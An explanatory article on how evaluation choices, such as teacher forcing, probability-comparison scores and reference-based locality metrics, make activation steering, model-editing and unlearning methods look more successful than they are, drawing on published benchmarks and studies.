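# How evaluation conventions decide which steering, editing and unlearning methods look successful

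## Four ways to change a model from the inside, and how papers score them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Two sets of numbers, the weights and the activations, determine what it writes. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one request to the next. The network computes the activations afresh for each text, layer by layer. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has a vector of activations called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to.

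The usual ways of changing a model's behaviour require no knowledge of its internals. A user can reword the prompt, and a developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the wanted behaviour. Other researchers try to change behaviour by working on the internals directly. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, sorts the methods into those that scale or replace activations, those that add vectors to activations, and those that permanently update a chosen subset of the weights. Four families of methods have their own tests and vocabulary: activation steering, model editing, unlearning, and interventions on sparse autoencoders.

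### The four families

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, often by adding a fixed vector, and leaves the weights alone. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, obtained such a vector from two one-word prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted one set from the other. While the model processed an ordinary prompt, they added a multiple of that difference to its residual stream:

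h′ = h + c (h₊ − h₋)

Here h is the ordinary activation, h₊ and h₋ are the activations recorded for "Love" and "Hate", and c is the steering strength. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love. A later variant, contrastive activation addition, averages the difference over many pairs of examples. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used 900 examples to build the vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

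Model editing rewrites a stored fact, and the change lasts. The standard illustration comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who set out to make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. Their method, ROME, is of the locate-then-edit kind: find the weights thought to carry a fact, then change only those. To find them, the researchers scrambled the subject's name in the input so that the model lost the answer, then restored internal activations piece by piece to see which ones brought it back. To make the edit, they treated one layer's weight matrix W as a lookup table, in which a key vector standing for the subject retrieves a value vector standing for what the model recalls about it. ROME computes a new matrix Ŵ as follows:

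minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

K and V hold the keys and values already in the table, and k\* and v\* are the new pair. The constraint stores the new fact that the Space Needle is in Paris, and the minimisation keeps the other entries as close as possible to their original values.

Unlearning aims to remove something a model has learned, such as a copyrighted book or a private person's details. When the target is a known part of the training data, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal result as the model that would come from training again without that part. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to approximate such a model for the Harry Potter novels. For each token in the books, they estimated what a model not trained on them would predict, then fine-tuned the weights towards those predictions. The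 original model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, while the fine-tuned model completed it with a talking cat and a dragon. This method doesn't require knowing how the model works internally, though other unlearning methods change internal representations directly. Most methods that adjust weights by optimisation minimise the sum of a term for the material to forget (the forget set) and a term for the material to keep (the retain set), sometimes with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

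A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations accurately while keeping few features active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. Researchers label features by looking at the texts that activate them, and intervene by turning them up or down. In Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, they turned up a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Adjusting a feature can use the same arithmetic as activation steering, except that the direction comes from the dictionary instead of from contrasting prompts. Researchers can also suppress features to make a model unlearn something, so the families of methods overlap.

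All four are alternatives to retraining, and their obvious attraction is that they take less compute. Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning took about one GPU-hour, while pretraining the model they used took over 184,000. But ordinary fine-tuning also takes little compute, and the claimed advantage over it is precision, which means changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. Anthropic contrasted its bridge demonstration with both system prompts and fine-tuning and called it "a precise, surgical change". Turner and colleagues promised control over topic and sentiment "while preserving performance on off-target tasks". *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring edits, describes the goal of editing as inserting one fact without altering any of the model's other knowledge.

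Showing that a method made the intended change is much easier than showing that it changed nothing else. If an edit is meant to make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, one question can show whether it worked. Showing that the model's other answers stayed the same would, in principle, require asking every other possible question. A paper can test only a sample of these, so the strength of its claim to precision depends on how good that sample is.

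### What an evaluation has to settle

The target effect, or efficacy, is how far an intervention produces the change its designers wanted. A side effect is any other change it causes in the model's behaviour. Editing papers usually report side effects as locality or specificity, meaning how far facts unrelated to the edit stay the same, though *KnowledgeDebugger* uses "locality" to mean confining the edit to a small set of weights. Measuring these effects involves at least six choices.

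One convention is how a paper tests for the target effect. Turner and colleagues counted outputs containing words such as "bride" and "honeymoon" to see whether a model had shifted towards weddings. This method works for a topic but would not work for honesty. On one of their test sets, Meng and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the new answer had become the model's most probable continuation. More edits would pass a looser test that required only that the new answer had become more probable than the old one.

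The side effects that papers check vary even more. On that same test set, Meng and colleagues checked one unrelated fact per edit. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checks steered models for fluency, relevance, language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, resistance to jailbreaks, needless refusals, social bias and truthfulness. It reports each result as a difference from the unmodified model on the same prompts, which matters because that model may already have been biased or clumsy.

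Most steering methods have an adjustable strength. Too little may do nothing, while too much may reduce the output to gibberish. The operating point is the single strength or setting at which a paper reports a method's results. Raj's explicit rule is to choose the strength with the largest target gain among those whose loss on three capability benchmarks stays within a stated budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The rule takes the pessimistic end of each loss's confidence interval, and it allows a strength of zero if nothing else qualifies. Another approach combines the measures into one score and picks the strength that maximises it. For part of their study, Yang and colleagues rate expression of the target concept, relevance and fluency out of 2 each, then take the harmonic mean. A fluent, relevant answer that ignores the concept then scores 0, where an ordinary average would give it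 1.33. They also plot target effect against side effects over a range of strengths, which avoids picking one.

A baseline is a simpler or standard method, such as prompting, that researchers compare with a new one. Yang and colleagues include prompting and two forms of fine-tuning. Turner and colleagues left out fine-tuning, saying they wanted to consider lighter-weight interventions. Some papers, including *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024), instead use "baseline" to mean the unmodified model. That comparison is also necessary, but it can only show that a method has an effect. Deciding whether to prefer the method requires comparing it with the alternatives.

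The test inputs can be multiple-choice questions, where the researcher reads off the probability of each option, or open-ended prompts, where the model writes a response. They can also be easy or hard for the method. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) wrote 210 open-ended prompts that leave room for almost any topic, such as a request for a favourite dad joke. They avoided prompts like a calculus problem, which has a right answer and leaves no sensible way to bring in an unrelated topic such as unicorns. They say that testing on such open-ended prompts measures a kind of upper bound.

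Open-ended text also needs a grader, and increasingly this is another language model, called an LLM judge. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini mark each response 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expressed the target concept. Bhalla and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to rate coherence and compared its ratings with those of human readers. A judge's instructions are part of the measurement because they determine, for instance, whether a response earns credit for mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in the middle of a recipe.

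### An invented comparison

Suppose two teams, A and B, each have a steering method for making a chatbot write more formally, and each tries its method at a low and a high strength. The figures below are made up and show percentage-point changes from the unmodified model: the rise in the share of answers that a judge marks as formal, the fall in accuracy on a knowledge quiz, the fall in the share of answers marked fluent, and the rise in refusals of harmless requests.

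| Method and strength | Formality gained | Quiz accuracy lost | Fluency lost | Refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 30 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| B, low | 24 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| A, high | 45 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| B, high | 52 | 4 | 12 | 3 |

A paper that checks side effects only with the quiz will find A better on both the intended effect and side effects at the low strength, and B better on both at the high strength. If it checks fluency instead, it will find that A does less damage at either strength. If it checks refusals, it will find that B does.

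Even without sampling error, papers that agree on a rule like Raj's can accurately report different results, depending on which measures they protect and what budget they set. If only the quiz is protected, with a budget of 3 points, neither method may use its high strength, and A wins by 30 to 24. With a budget of 5 points, B's high strength qualifies, and B wins by 52 to 30. If all three measures are protected at 5 points, A has no usable setting, because it adds 7 points of refusals even at low strength. B is then limited to its low strength and wins with 24.

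### Conventions, and how they mislead

Most of these choices are evaluation conventions, meaning that papers inherit them from earlier papers and seldom defend them. Meng and colleagues took one of their tests from previous editing papers and reported three scores on it, for the edited statement, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) says the editing literature has traditionally evaluated essentially the same three things. *ALOE* (2026), which proposes a new editing method, uses them to describe the task itself. An edit to someone's birthplace, for example, should still hold when the question is reworded and should not change the answer about that person's employer. In steering, Yang and colleagues take their harmonic-mean score from AxBench, a benchmark that compares steering with prompting.

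Researchers have good reasons to reuse tests from earlier papers. Shared tests let readers compare papers, and a researcher who designs a new test for a new method may be suspected of choosing one the method would pass. However, in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue that a benchmark score at best measures performance on a particular dataset and learning problem, and that any wider conclusion requires further assumptions. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) use the title phrase to describe how a method can look superior for reasons other than its merits, such as which tasks a benchmark includes.

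Evaluation conventions can mislead in three ways when a method changes a model's internals. The first is by inflating the target effect, so that the method seems to change the model more than a user would see. Suppose the formality scores in the table had come from multiple-choice questions in which the model picks the more formal of two sentences. B's gain of 52 points might shrink to 15 once the model had to write its own letters. Retesting the method under more realistic conditions would reveal the problem.

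A convention can also leave a side effect unmeasured. Every published figure may then be correct without showing the damage. Without the refusals column, A at low strength looks like the safest entry in the table. To find the damage, someone has to suspect that particular kind of harm and design a new test for it.

A missing baseline is harder to notice, because the measurements of both methods can be complete and sound. Suppose a one-line instruction to write formally gained 55 points and worsened each side effect by only one point. It would beat both methods, but further testing of A and B alone would not show that.

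## Model editing: success scores that supplied part of the answer

When Meng and colleagues introduced ROME in 2022, they wanted a harder test than the one they had taken from earlier papers, because in tests of that kind the unedited model often already gave the new answer a high probability. They built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The false answers generally start out less probable than the true ones. A typical record also includes two rewordings of the statement, three openings for the model to continue, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects to test locality.

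CounterFact's main measure of target effect is the Efficacy Score. It is the share of edits after which

P(new answer) > P(old answer)

This is a loose test. Suppose that after an edit, the model gives "Paris" a 3% probability of following "The Space Needle is in" and gives "Seattle" 2%. The edit counts as a success, even though the other 95% goes to words such as "the" or "downtown". If any of those words has a probability above 3%, a model that always picks the most probable word will choose neither city as the next word.

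The looseness of the test mattered little for ROME, at least on the edited statement itself. Meng and colleagues also reported the average gap between the two probabilities, which shows differences that the pass rate alone would hide. On GPT-2 XL, ROME passed the test on 100.0% of statements with an average gap of 97.9 percentage points, so the new answer was close to certain. KE, an older method in which a second network predicts the weight change, passed on 84.3% with an average gap of only 33.9 points, so many of its passes must have been narrow. On reworded statements, even ROME's gap shrank to 62.7 points, though its pass rate was still 96.4%.

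Edited models can pass a test of whether the new answer became more likely than before much more often than they produce that answer. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scored the same edited models both ways. When EMMET, a descendant of ROME, was used to make edits from the Wiki-Counterfact dataset to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 62.6% of the edits passed the probability comparison, but the model produced the exact new answer for only 10.8%.

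The choice of score can also change which method ranks first. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) compared MEMIT, the successor to ROME that edits many facts at once, with two editors that leave the weights alone and put new facts in the prompt. One puts in all the facts and the other retrieves a few relevant ones. On CounterFact with GPT-J, MEMIT scored highest by probability comparison, with 86.6% against 80.0% for the retrieving editor and 79.4% for the other. When the researchers instead let the model write 20 tokens and searched them for the new answer, MEMIT scored 46.2% and the prompt-based editors scored 50.5% and 51.1%. The original MEMIT paper uses probability comparison on this dataset.

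Searching generated text for the expected answer can also count wrong answers as successes. When asked where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, one edited model wrote about the Italian Parliament and later mentioned that he was born in Rome. The search counted this as a success because "Rome" was the expected answer. Pohl and colleagues found that such false matches became more common once the text ran beyond about 30 tokens.

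### Teacher forcing and cut-off answers

Many editing papers instead score an answer token by token, using teacher forcing. According to *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), the evaluator joins the question to the correct answer, runs the model once over the whole string, and reads off its prediction at each position in the answer, so the model never has to continue from its own words.

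Suppose a researcher edits a model to say that a certain engineer studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the edit fails. The model would now answer "Stanford". For simplicity, treat each word as one token:

| What the model receives | Its prediction | Correct word | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Stanford | Massachusetts | 0 |
| The question, then "Massachusetts" | Institute | Institute | 1 |
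| The question, then "Massachusetts Institute" | of | of | 1 |
| The question, then "Massachusetts Institute of" | Technology | Technology | 1 |

The score is three out of four, or 75%. If the model had written the answer itself, it would have produced "Stanford University" and scored zero. The three correct predictions also don't show that the edit worked, since almost any language model can finish the name once it has the first word. Pohl and colleagues report that even an unedited GPT-J scored 27.8% by token matching on zsRE, the question set that Meng and colleagues had found too easy. It scored 6.6% when it had to write the answer.

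Teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer, because the model makes only one prediction for each token of the correct answer. Suppose a second edit works better, and the model writes "Massachusetts Institute of Technology in Stanford, California". An evaluator who cuts the output after four words sees a perfect answer. The same happens if the model writes freely but the evaluator truncates the output to the target's length.

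Teacher forcing is practical because one pass through the model takes little compute and nobody has to decide whether a differently worded answer is correct. If the target is a single token, there is no earlier part of the answer to reveal, but the evaluator still ignores whatever the model would have written next.

### What happens when the model has to answer by itself

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much these habits raised success scores. (This is not the Yang team that tested the side effects of steering.) They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets. For each model they kept only the questions it had originally got wrong, so any correct answer after an edit was an improvement. The edits supply true answers, as a developer correcting a model would.

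They tested six methods on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, except for one technically incompatible combination. Besides ROME and MEMIT, the methods were FT-M, a form of fine-tuning; MEND, which trains a second network to predict weight changes; GRACE, which stores corrections in a separate codebook; and WISE, which adds a side memory and a router that determines when to use it.

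Their realistic protocol differed from the usual one in four ways, which they call modules:

- **Input:** a short instruction to answer the question came before it, where the usual protocol gives the bare question used for the edit.
- **Generation:** the model continued from its own words instead of the correct ones.
- **Truncation:** the output ended at a natural stopping point, such as a full stop or a new line, instead of at the target's length.
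- **Metric:** an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked the whole answer right or wrong, replacing the share of matching tokens.

In a first test on Llama-2-7b-chat, the six methods averaged 38.5%. Across all three models, average reliability (success on the edited question itself) was 95.6% under the usual protocol and 38.9% under the realistic one. Harder questions explain little of the difference, since the same change of protocol lowered the average from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

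The methods did not all fall equally. These are the QAEdit results for Llama-2-7b-chat:

| Method | Usual protocol (%) | Realistic protocol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 |

WISE and GRACE score higher than ROME and MEMIT in the first column but much lower in the second. The usual scores are also so close together that they barely distinguish the methods. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, leads in both columns, even though the field presents its methods as an improvement on fine-tuning.

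To see which module did the damage, Yang and colleagues ran controlled comparisons on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results can be arranged as a series of cumulative changes, each row keeping the changes above it:

| Protocol | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual protocol | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add an instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
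| Let the model use its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Use an LLM judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Let the output end naturally | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

In the abstract of the published version, Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe flaw because it leaks both the content and the length of the correct answer. The table separates the two leaks, and the length leak is larger for every method except GRACE. Removing the correct words lowered ROME's score by 7.9 points, and removing the correct length lowered it by 22.7. Without the instruction, the drops were 1.8 and 47.6 points.

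After giving the correct answer, the models sometimes wrote false statements and sometimes only useless text. One model answered that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st" and then said that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Another named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics and then kept repeating his name. A user might forgive the second answer. Part of the fall in scores therefore reflects a failure to stop, which is a real defect but different from failing to learn the fact.

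The instruction lowered scores when the evaluator cut the output to length, but it also helped models stop. When the output ended naturally, FT-M scored 20.2% without the instruction and 52.8% with it. Different "realistic" tests can therefore give quite different results, and 38.5% comes from one of them.

GRACE's score probably fell for a different reason than the others did. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results of both GRACE and WISE mainly to errors that follow a correct answer. That fits WISE, which lost most of its remaining score in the last row of the table. But GRACE lost more than half its score when the instruction was added, while the evaluator was still supplying the correct words. Its corrections seem tied to the exact form of the question used in the edit.

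### A thousand edits in a row

All of these results come from single edits, with the researchers restoring the original model each time, but a developer would want corrections to accumulate. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another, average accuracy under the realistic protocol fell to 9.3%. Most of that average came from one method, FT-M, which averaged 40.5%, while the other five averaged about 3%.

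The older scoring would also have revealed much of this failure, since average reliability under it fell to between 37% and 49%, depending on the model. Testing one edit at a time hid more of the failure than the scoring did. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used MEMIT to make five batches of 20 edits and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch scored well at first, but its scores fell sharply as later edits disrupted it.

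How far a method collapses also depends on how researchers run it. In Yang and colleagues' study, MEMIT scored 0% after 1,000 CounterFact edits made one at a time to Llama-3-8b, even under the usual protocol. Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to the instruction-tuned version of the same model, using a variant of the dataset, and the edited model gave the exact new answer 98.2% of the time. They worked in batches of 100 and added earlier edits to the set of facts that each new batch had to preserve. Meng and colleagues described ROME as a tool for understanding how models store facts, one that edits a single fact at a time, and had never claimed that it could handle long sequences of edits.

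### Negated and true-or-false questions

An edited model can produce the new answer fluently without having learned the new fact. Liu and colleagues suspected that edits tie the new answer to the subject's name, regardless of what the rest of the sentence means. To test this, they used a CounterFact edit that changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, then gave the edited model the opening "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned the new fact should continue with almost anything except "English".

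The study tested nine locate-then-edit methods on two models and four datasets. On CounterFact, Llama-3-8B-Instruct edited with MEMIT gave the new answer on 98.2% of ordinary prompts and 69.4% of negated ones. The other eight methods scored between 66.9% and 76.7% on the negated prompts.

On Wiki-Counterfact, however, MEMIT scored 77.5% on ordinary prompts and 6.2% on negated ones, and none of the nine methods exceeded 9% on negated prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that every method collapses on every dataset. The paper also says that negated scores are usually higher on Wiki-Counterfact than elsewhere, but its results table shows them far lower. Under the older probability comparison, MEMIT scored 94.6% on ordinary prompts and 80.3% on negated ones. After "is not", the edited model usually still gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, but it rarely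 outputs the new answer. Whether the edits fail on this dataset therefore depends on which score one accepts.

The study also gives no score for the unedited models on the negated prompts, so those prompts have no control. An unedited model could complete the sentence about Darrieux with "English" and be right. Models also have trouble with negation in general. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) found that unedited models often misjudged negated statements as hallucinations, and that editing in negated facts did not solve the problem. That experiment asked models to classify text, not complete it, so it can't supply the missing score, but it does suggest that editing may not account for the whole 69.4%.

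Liu and colleagues ran a further test that avoids most of this difficulty. They edited the model with the negated statement, that Darrieux's mother language is *not* English, and then gave it the ordinary prompt. Such edits often made the model assert what they denied. With MEMIT, the model gave the denied answer 81.5% of the time on CounterFact and 43.6% on Wiki-Counterfact. An unedited model should seldom do so on CounterFact, because that dataset's false answers start out improbable.

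This may be because these methods change what the model retrieves at the last token of the subject's name. A language model processes text from left to right, so at "Darrieux" it has not yet reached "is" or "is not". Later layers and later tokens can still take the negation into account, and the Wiki-Counterfact results suggest that they sometimes do.

The same researchers also asked edited models whether the new statement was true or false, so that the correct response no longer contained the new answer. On CounterFact, MEMIT's score fell from 98.2% to 64.6% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 93.4% to 37.3% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This time the researchers used the unedited model as a control, excluding statements that a model had called true both before and after editing. An unedited model would therefore score zero, so these scores should not be compared with the 50% expected from guessing.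 On Llama, the edit changed the verdict in most of the remaining cases.

But the correct answer in the true-or-false test is always "true", so a model that had only become more likely to say "true" would score well. This may explain EMMET's results with Qwen on one dataset, where the edited model gave the new answer on 38.2% of ordinary prompts but scored 74.1% on true-or-false questions. Adding false statements about the same subjects would have shown whether it does.

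### Putting the new fact in the prompt

Neither critique compared editing with retrieval, the obvious alternative, which stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that such methods might do better on question answering, but limited their study to editing itself. Liu and colleagues treated retrieval as out of scope.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, included it. They let each model write its own answers and had a larger model judge whether the meaning was correct. Their retrieval baseline, SCR, beat all the methods that change or add parameters in their main tests. On a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with questions from zsRE, the results for the edited questions were:

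| Method | Single edits (%) | Sequential edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3 | 3 |
| ROME | 36 | 1 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 | 46 |
| SCR | 85 | 90 |

AlphaEdit, a newer locate-then-edit method designed to protect existing knowledge, was the only parameter-changing method that still worked after the sequence of edits. Both SCR and AlphaEdit did worse on questions that required the model to use a new fact, such as by reasoning from it or reversing it. After sequential edits, SCR scored 45.3% on these questions and AlphaEdit scored 7.6%. Ren and colleagues also tested edits that describe whole events, and SCR did best in nearly all settings.

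This result has caveats. SCR appears to come from the same research group, which had good reason to run it well. Retrieval also slows each answer, whereas editing existing weights adds no delay once the edit is made. Pohl and colleagues, who used older and smaller models and did not tune their retrieval editor, found more mixed results. The editors that used the prompt did better than MEMIT with small numbers of edits, particularly on questions that required inference, but MEMIT held up better as the number of edits grew.

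Retrieval and editing can also serve different purposes. A researcher who edits a fact to learn where a model stores it gains nothing from putting the fact in the prompt. But retrieval may be the best option for a developer who only wants correct answers, and a comparison among editing methods leaves it out.

### How editing papers have responded

Some editing researchers have accepted the criticism of teacher forcing and changed their tests. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) cites the study by Yang and colleagues and treats answers that the model generates from its own preceding words as a core measure. It gives the same explanation as they do for why older methods did well under teacher forcing but "degrade substantially" without it.

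Other evaluations have fixed only part of the problem. *HoReN* (2026), which introduces another editing method, lets the model continue from its own words but still fixes the output to the target's length and counts matching tokens. Yang and colleagues had tested this combination on Llama-3-8b, with no instruction before the question, and FT-M scored 100.0% and ROME 96.7%. When they let the output end naturally and had a judge mark it, FT-M scored 20.2% and ROME 47.8%.

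## Model editing: measuring what an edit leaves unchanged

An edit can install its new fact perfectly and still damage other facts. Editing papers usually check for that damage with one of two kinds of question. CounterFact has neighbourhood prompts about other subjects whose true answer is the same as the edited subject's. For the edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, one such prompt is "The native language of Montesquieu is". A clumsy edit seems more likely to make the model treat other native French speakers as English speakers than to change its answer for the boiling point of water. The locality questions in zsRE are unrelated to the edit. One is about who played Desmond Doss's father in the film *Hacksaw Ridge*.

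Each dataset has its usual score. On CounterFact, an edited model passes a neighbourhood prompt if

P\*(old answer) > P\*(new answer)

where P\* is the probability that the edited model gives. This preference score is the Efficacy Score turned round, since here French should beat English. On zsRE, the score is the share of tokens in a reference answer, the one recorded in the dataset, that the edited model predicts under teacher forcing. Both habits persist: *HiEdit* (2026) compares probabilities on CounterFact, and *MuEdit* (2026) scores zsRE locality by whether the expected answer is the most probable one.

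Neither score compares the edited model's answers with the original model's. If an edit changed the model's answer for Montesquieu's native language from French to German, the model would still pass the preference test as long as French stayed more likely than English. A model so damaged that its preferences between answers were random would pass about half the time. Under reference matching, an edited model can fail for not giving an answer that the original model didn't give either.

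Papers often define locality as a comparison with the unedited model but don't make that comparison when they score it. *MetaKE* (2026) defines locality on zsRE as the share of unrelated prompts on which the model's top prediction is the same as before editing. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) give essentially the same definition in *AlphaEdit*. An unedited model must score 100% under this definition, but in their results the unedited Llama 3 8B scores 31.89%, and the same model scores 32.55% after 2,000 edits. They must have scored both against the dataset's answers.

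Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same figures and took the flat score as a sign that AlphaEdit preserves unrelated knowledge. They drew the same conclusion about newer models, including Qwen2.5-3B, whose score rose from 37.23% to 46.26%. But a nine-point rise means that many of the model's predictions changed.

### Mentioning the edited fact first

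In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) argued that ordinary neighbourhood prompts are unlikely to reveal an edit's side effects. They used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt first mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Related words such as "Vatican" also became more likely, which the preference score misses because it compares only two answers.

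Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the text of the edit in front of each neighbourhood prompt. The Montesquieu prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right continuation is still "French". They made one edit at a time with ROME, MEMIT and FT-L, which fine-tunes a single layer and caps how far each weight may move. These are the preference scores for GPT-J, the largest of their three models:

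| Method | CounterFact (%) | CounterFact+ (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 83 | 63 | 20 |
| FT-L | 79 | 54 | 25 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 42 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 | 46 |

Editing caused only part of the fall. Even the unedited model lost 20 points, because the added sentence contains the word "English" and language models tend to favour words that have just appeared in their input. FT-L lost only slightly more, but ROME and MEMIT lost more than twice as much. On GPT-2 XL, ROME dropped from 76% to 14%, while the unedited model dropped from 78% to 52%.

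The ranking also changed. On each of the three models, ROME or MEMIT scored best on the original prompts and FT-L scored best on the new, longer ones. FT-L's edits carry over poorly to reworded questions, so this result doesn't make it the better editor. But the longer prompts are closer to real use, since someone discussing Darrieux with an edited model may well mention another French speaker in the same conversation.

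### Reference answers the model never gave

CounterFact+ changes the prompts but keeps the dataset's answers. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* tests whether a dataset's reference answers match the answers a model gave before the edit. The researchers sampled 2,000 locality questions from zsRE and ran them through the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-5-nano judged that only 33% of the responses agreed with the reference. On the remaining two-thirds, an edited model could match the reference only by changing its answer, and the score would count that change as preservation.

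Teacher-forced accuracy hardly distinguishes the two groups. The unedited model scored 40.6% where it had agreed with the reference and 37.6% where it had not, so knowing the answer added only three points. Most of the score apparently comes from the preceding reference tokens that teacher forcing supplies.

Requiring the model to produce the whole reference answer removes that help but is far too strict. Even on questions where the judge found agreement, the model reproduced the exact string only 0.5% of the time. "MIT" fails to match "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", and so does a full sentence containing either name.

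Results were somewhat better on CounterFact, where 51% of the model's responses agreed with the reference. The preference score was 97.6% on those questions, but still 81.2% on the rest, where the model's own answer differed from the reference.

### Comparing the edited model with the original

The proposed remedy is to drop the reference answers. Both versions of the model read the same question, and the evaluator compares their probabilities for the next token, before either has written anything. Let P be the unedited model's distribution over possible next tokens and P\* the edited model's. The first measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

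D(P‖P\*) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / P\*(w)]

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had already used this measure in 2023. In their tests on GPT-J, adding the edit's text to the prompts raised it about elevenfold for MEMIT but less than twofold for FT-L.

A KL divergence of 0.4 means little to most readers, so the researchers add a second measure, top-k overlap. If S and S\* are the sets of the k most probable tokens before and after the edit, then

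overlap = |S ∩ S\*| / k

With k = 1, this is the share of questions on which the model's most probable next token stayed the same. Larger values of k measure changes among lower-ranked tokens.

In an invented example, the original model assigns 60% probability to French as Montesquieu's language, 20% to German, and 10% each to English and Latin. After the edit, French has 30%, German has 50%, and the other two are unchanged. The edit passes on the preference score because French is still more probable than English. Top-1 overlap is 0, top-2 overlap is 100%, and the KL divergence is about 0.23 (using natural logarithms).

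To compare the old and new measures, the researchers varied a setting that should affect locality. MEMIT minimises the error on the new facts plus a penalty:

λ Σ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

Here Δ is the change to the weights and kⱼ is the key for a fact to be preserved. If Δkⱼ is zero, the edited layer retrieves exactly what it did before. A larger λ therefore protects existing knowledge more strongly. The researchers made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct at each of five values, which span a ten-thousandfold range:

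| Penalty (λ) | Preference score (%) | Top-1 overlap (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 0.015 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 0.127 |
| 15,000 (the usual value) | 87.7 | 76.8 | 0.431 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 74.3 | 0.539 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 0.552 |

The preference score stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, while top-1 overlap ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%. A paper that used only the preference score could report that 2,000 edits at the usual penalty reduced locality by 1.6 points. Top-1 overlap shows that the same edits changed the model's most probable next token on nearly a quarter of the prompts.

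Still, the preference score ranked the settings in almost the right order. The researchers measured a Kendall's tau of 0.87 between its ranking and the penalty's, where 1 means two rankings agree completely, −1 means one reverses the other, and values near 0 mean they are unrelated. The preference score's main weakness here is therefore its very narrow range.

On zsRE, the old score, teacher-forced accuracy, moved in the wrong direction, rising from 38.5% before editing to 43.4% at the usual penalty while top-1 overlap fell to 43.6%. The study reports a tau of 0.60 for this score, but it omits the signs of its correlations, and this score mostly improved as the model drifted further.

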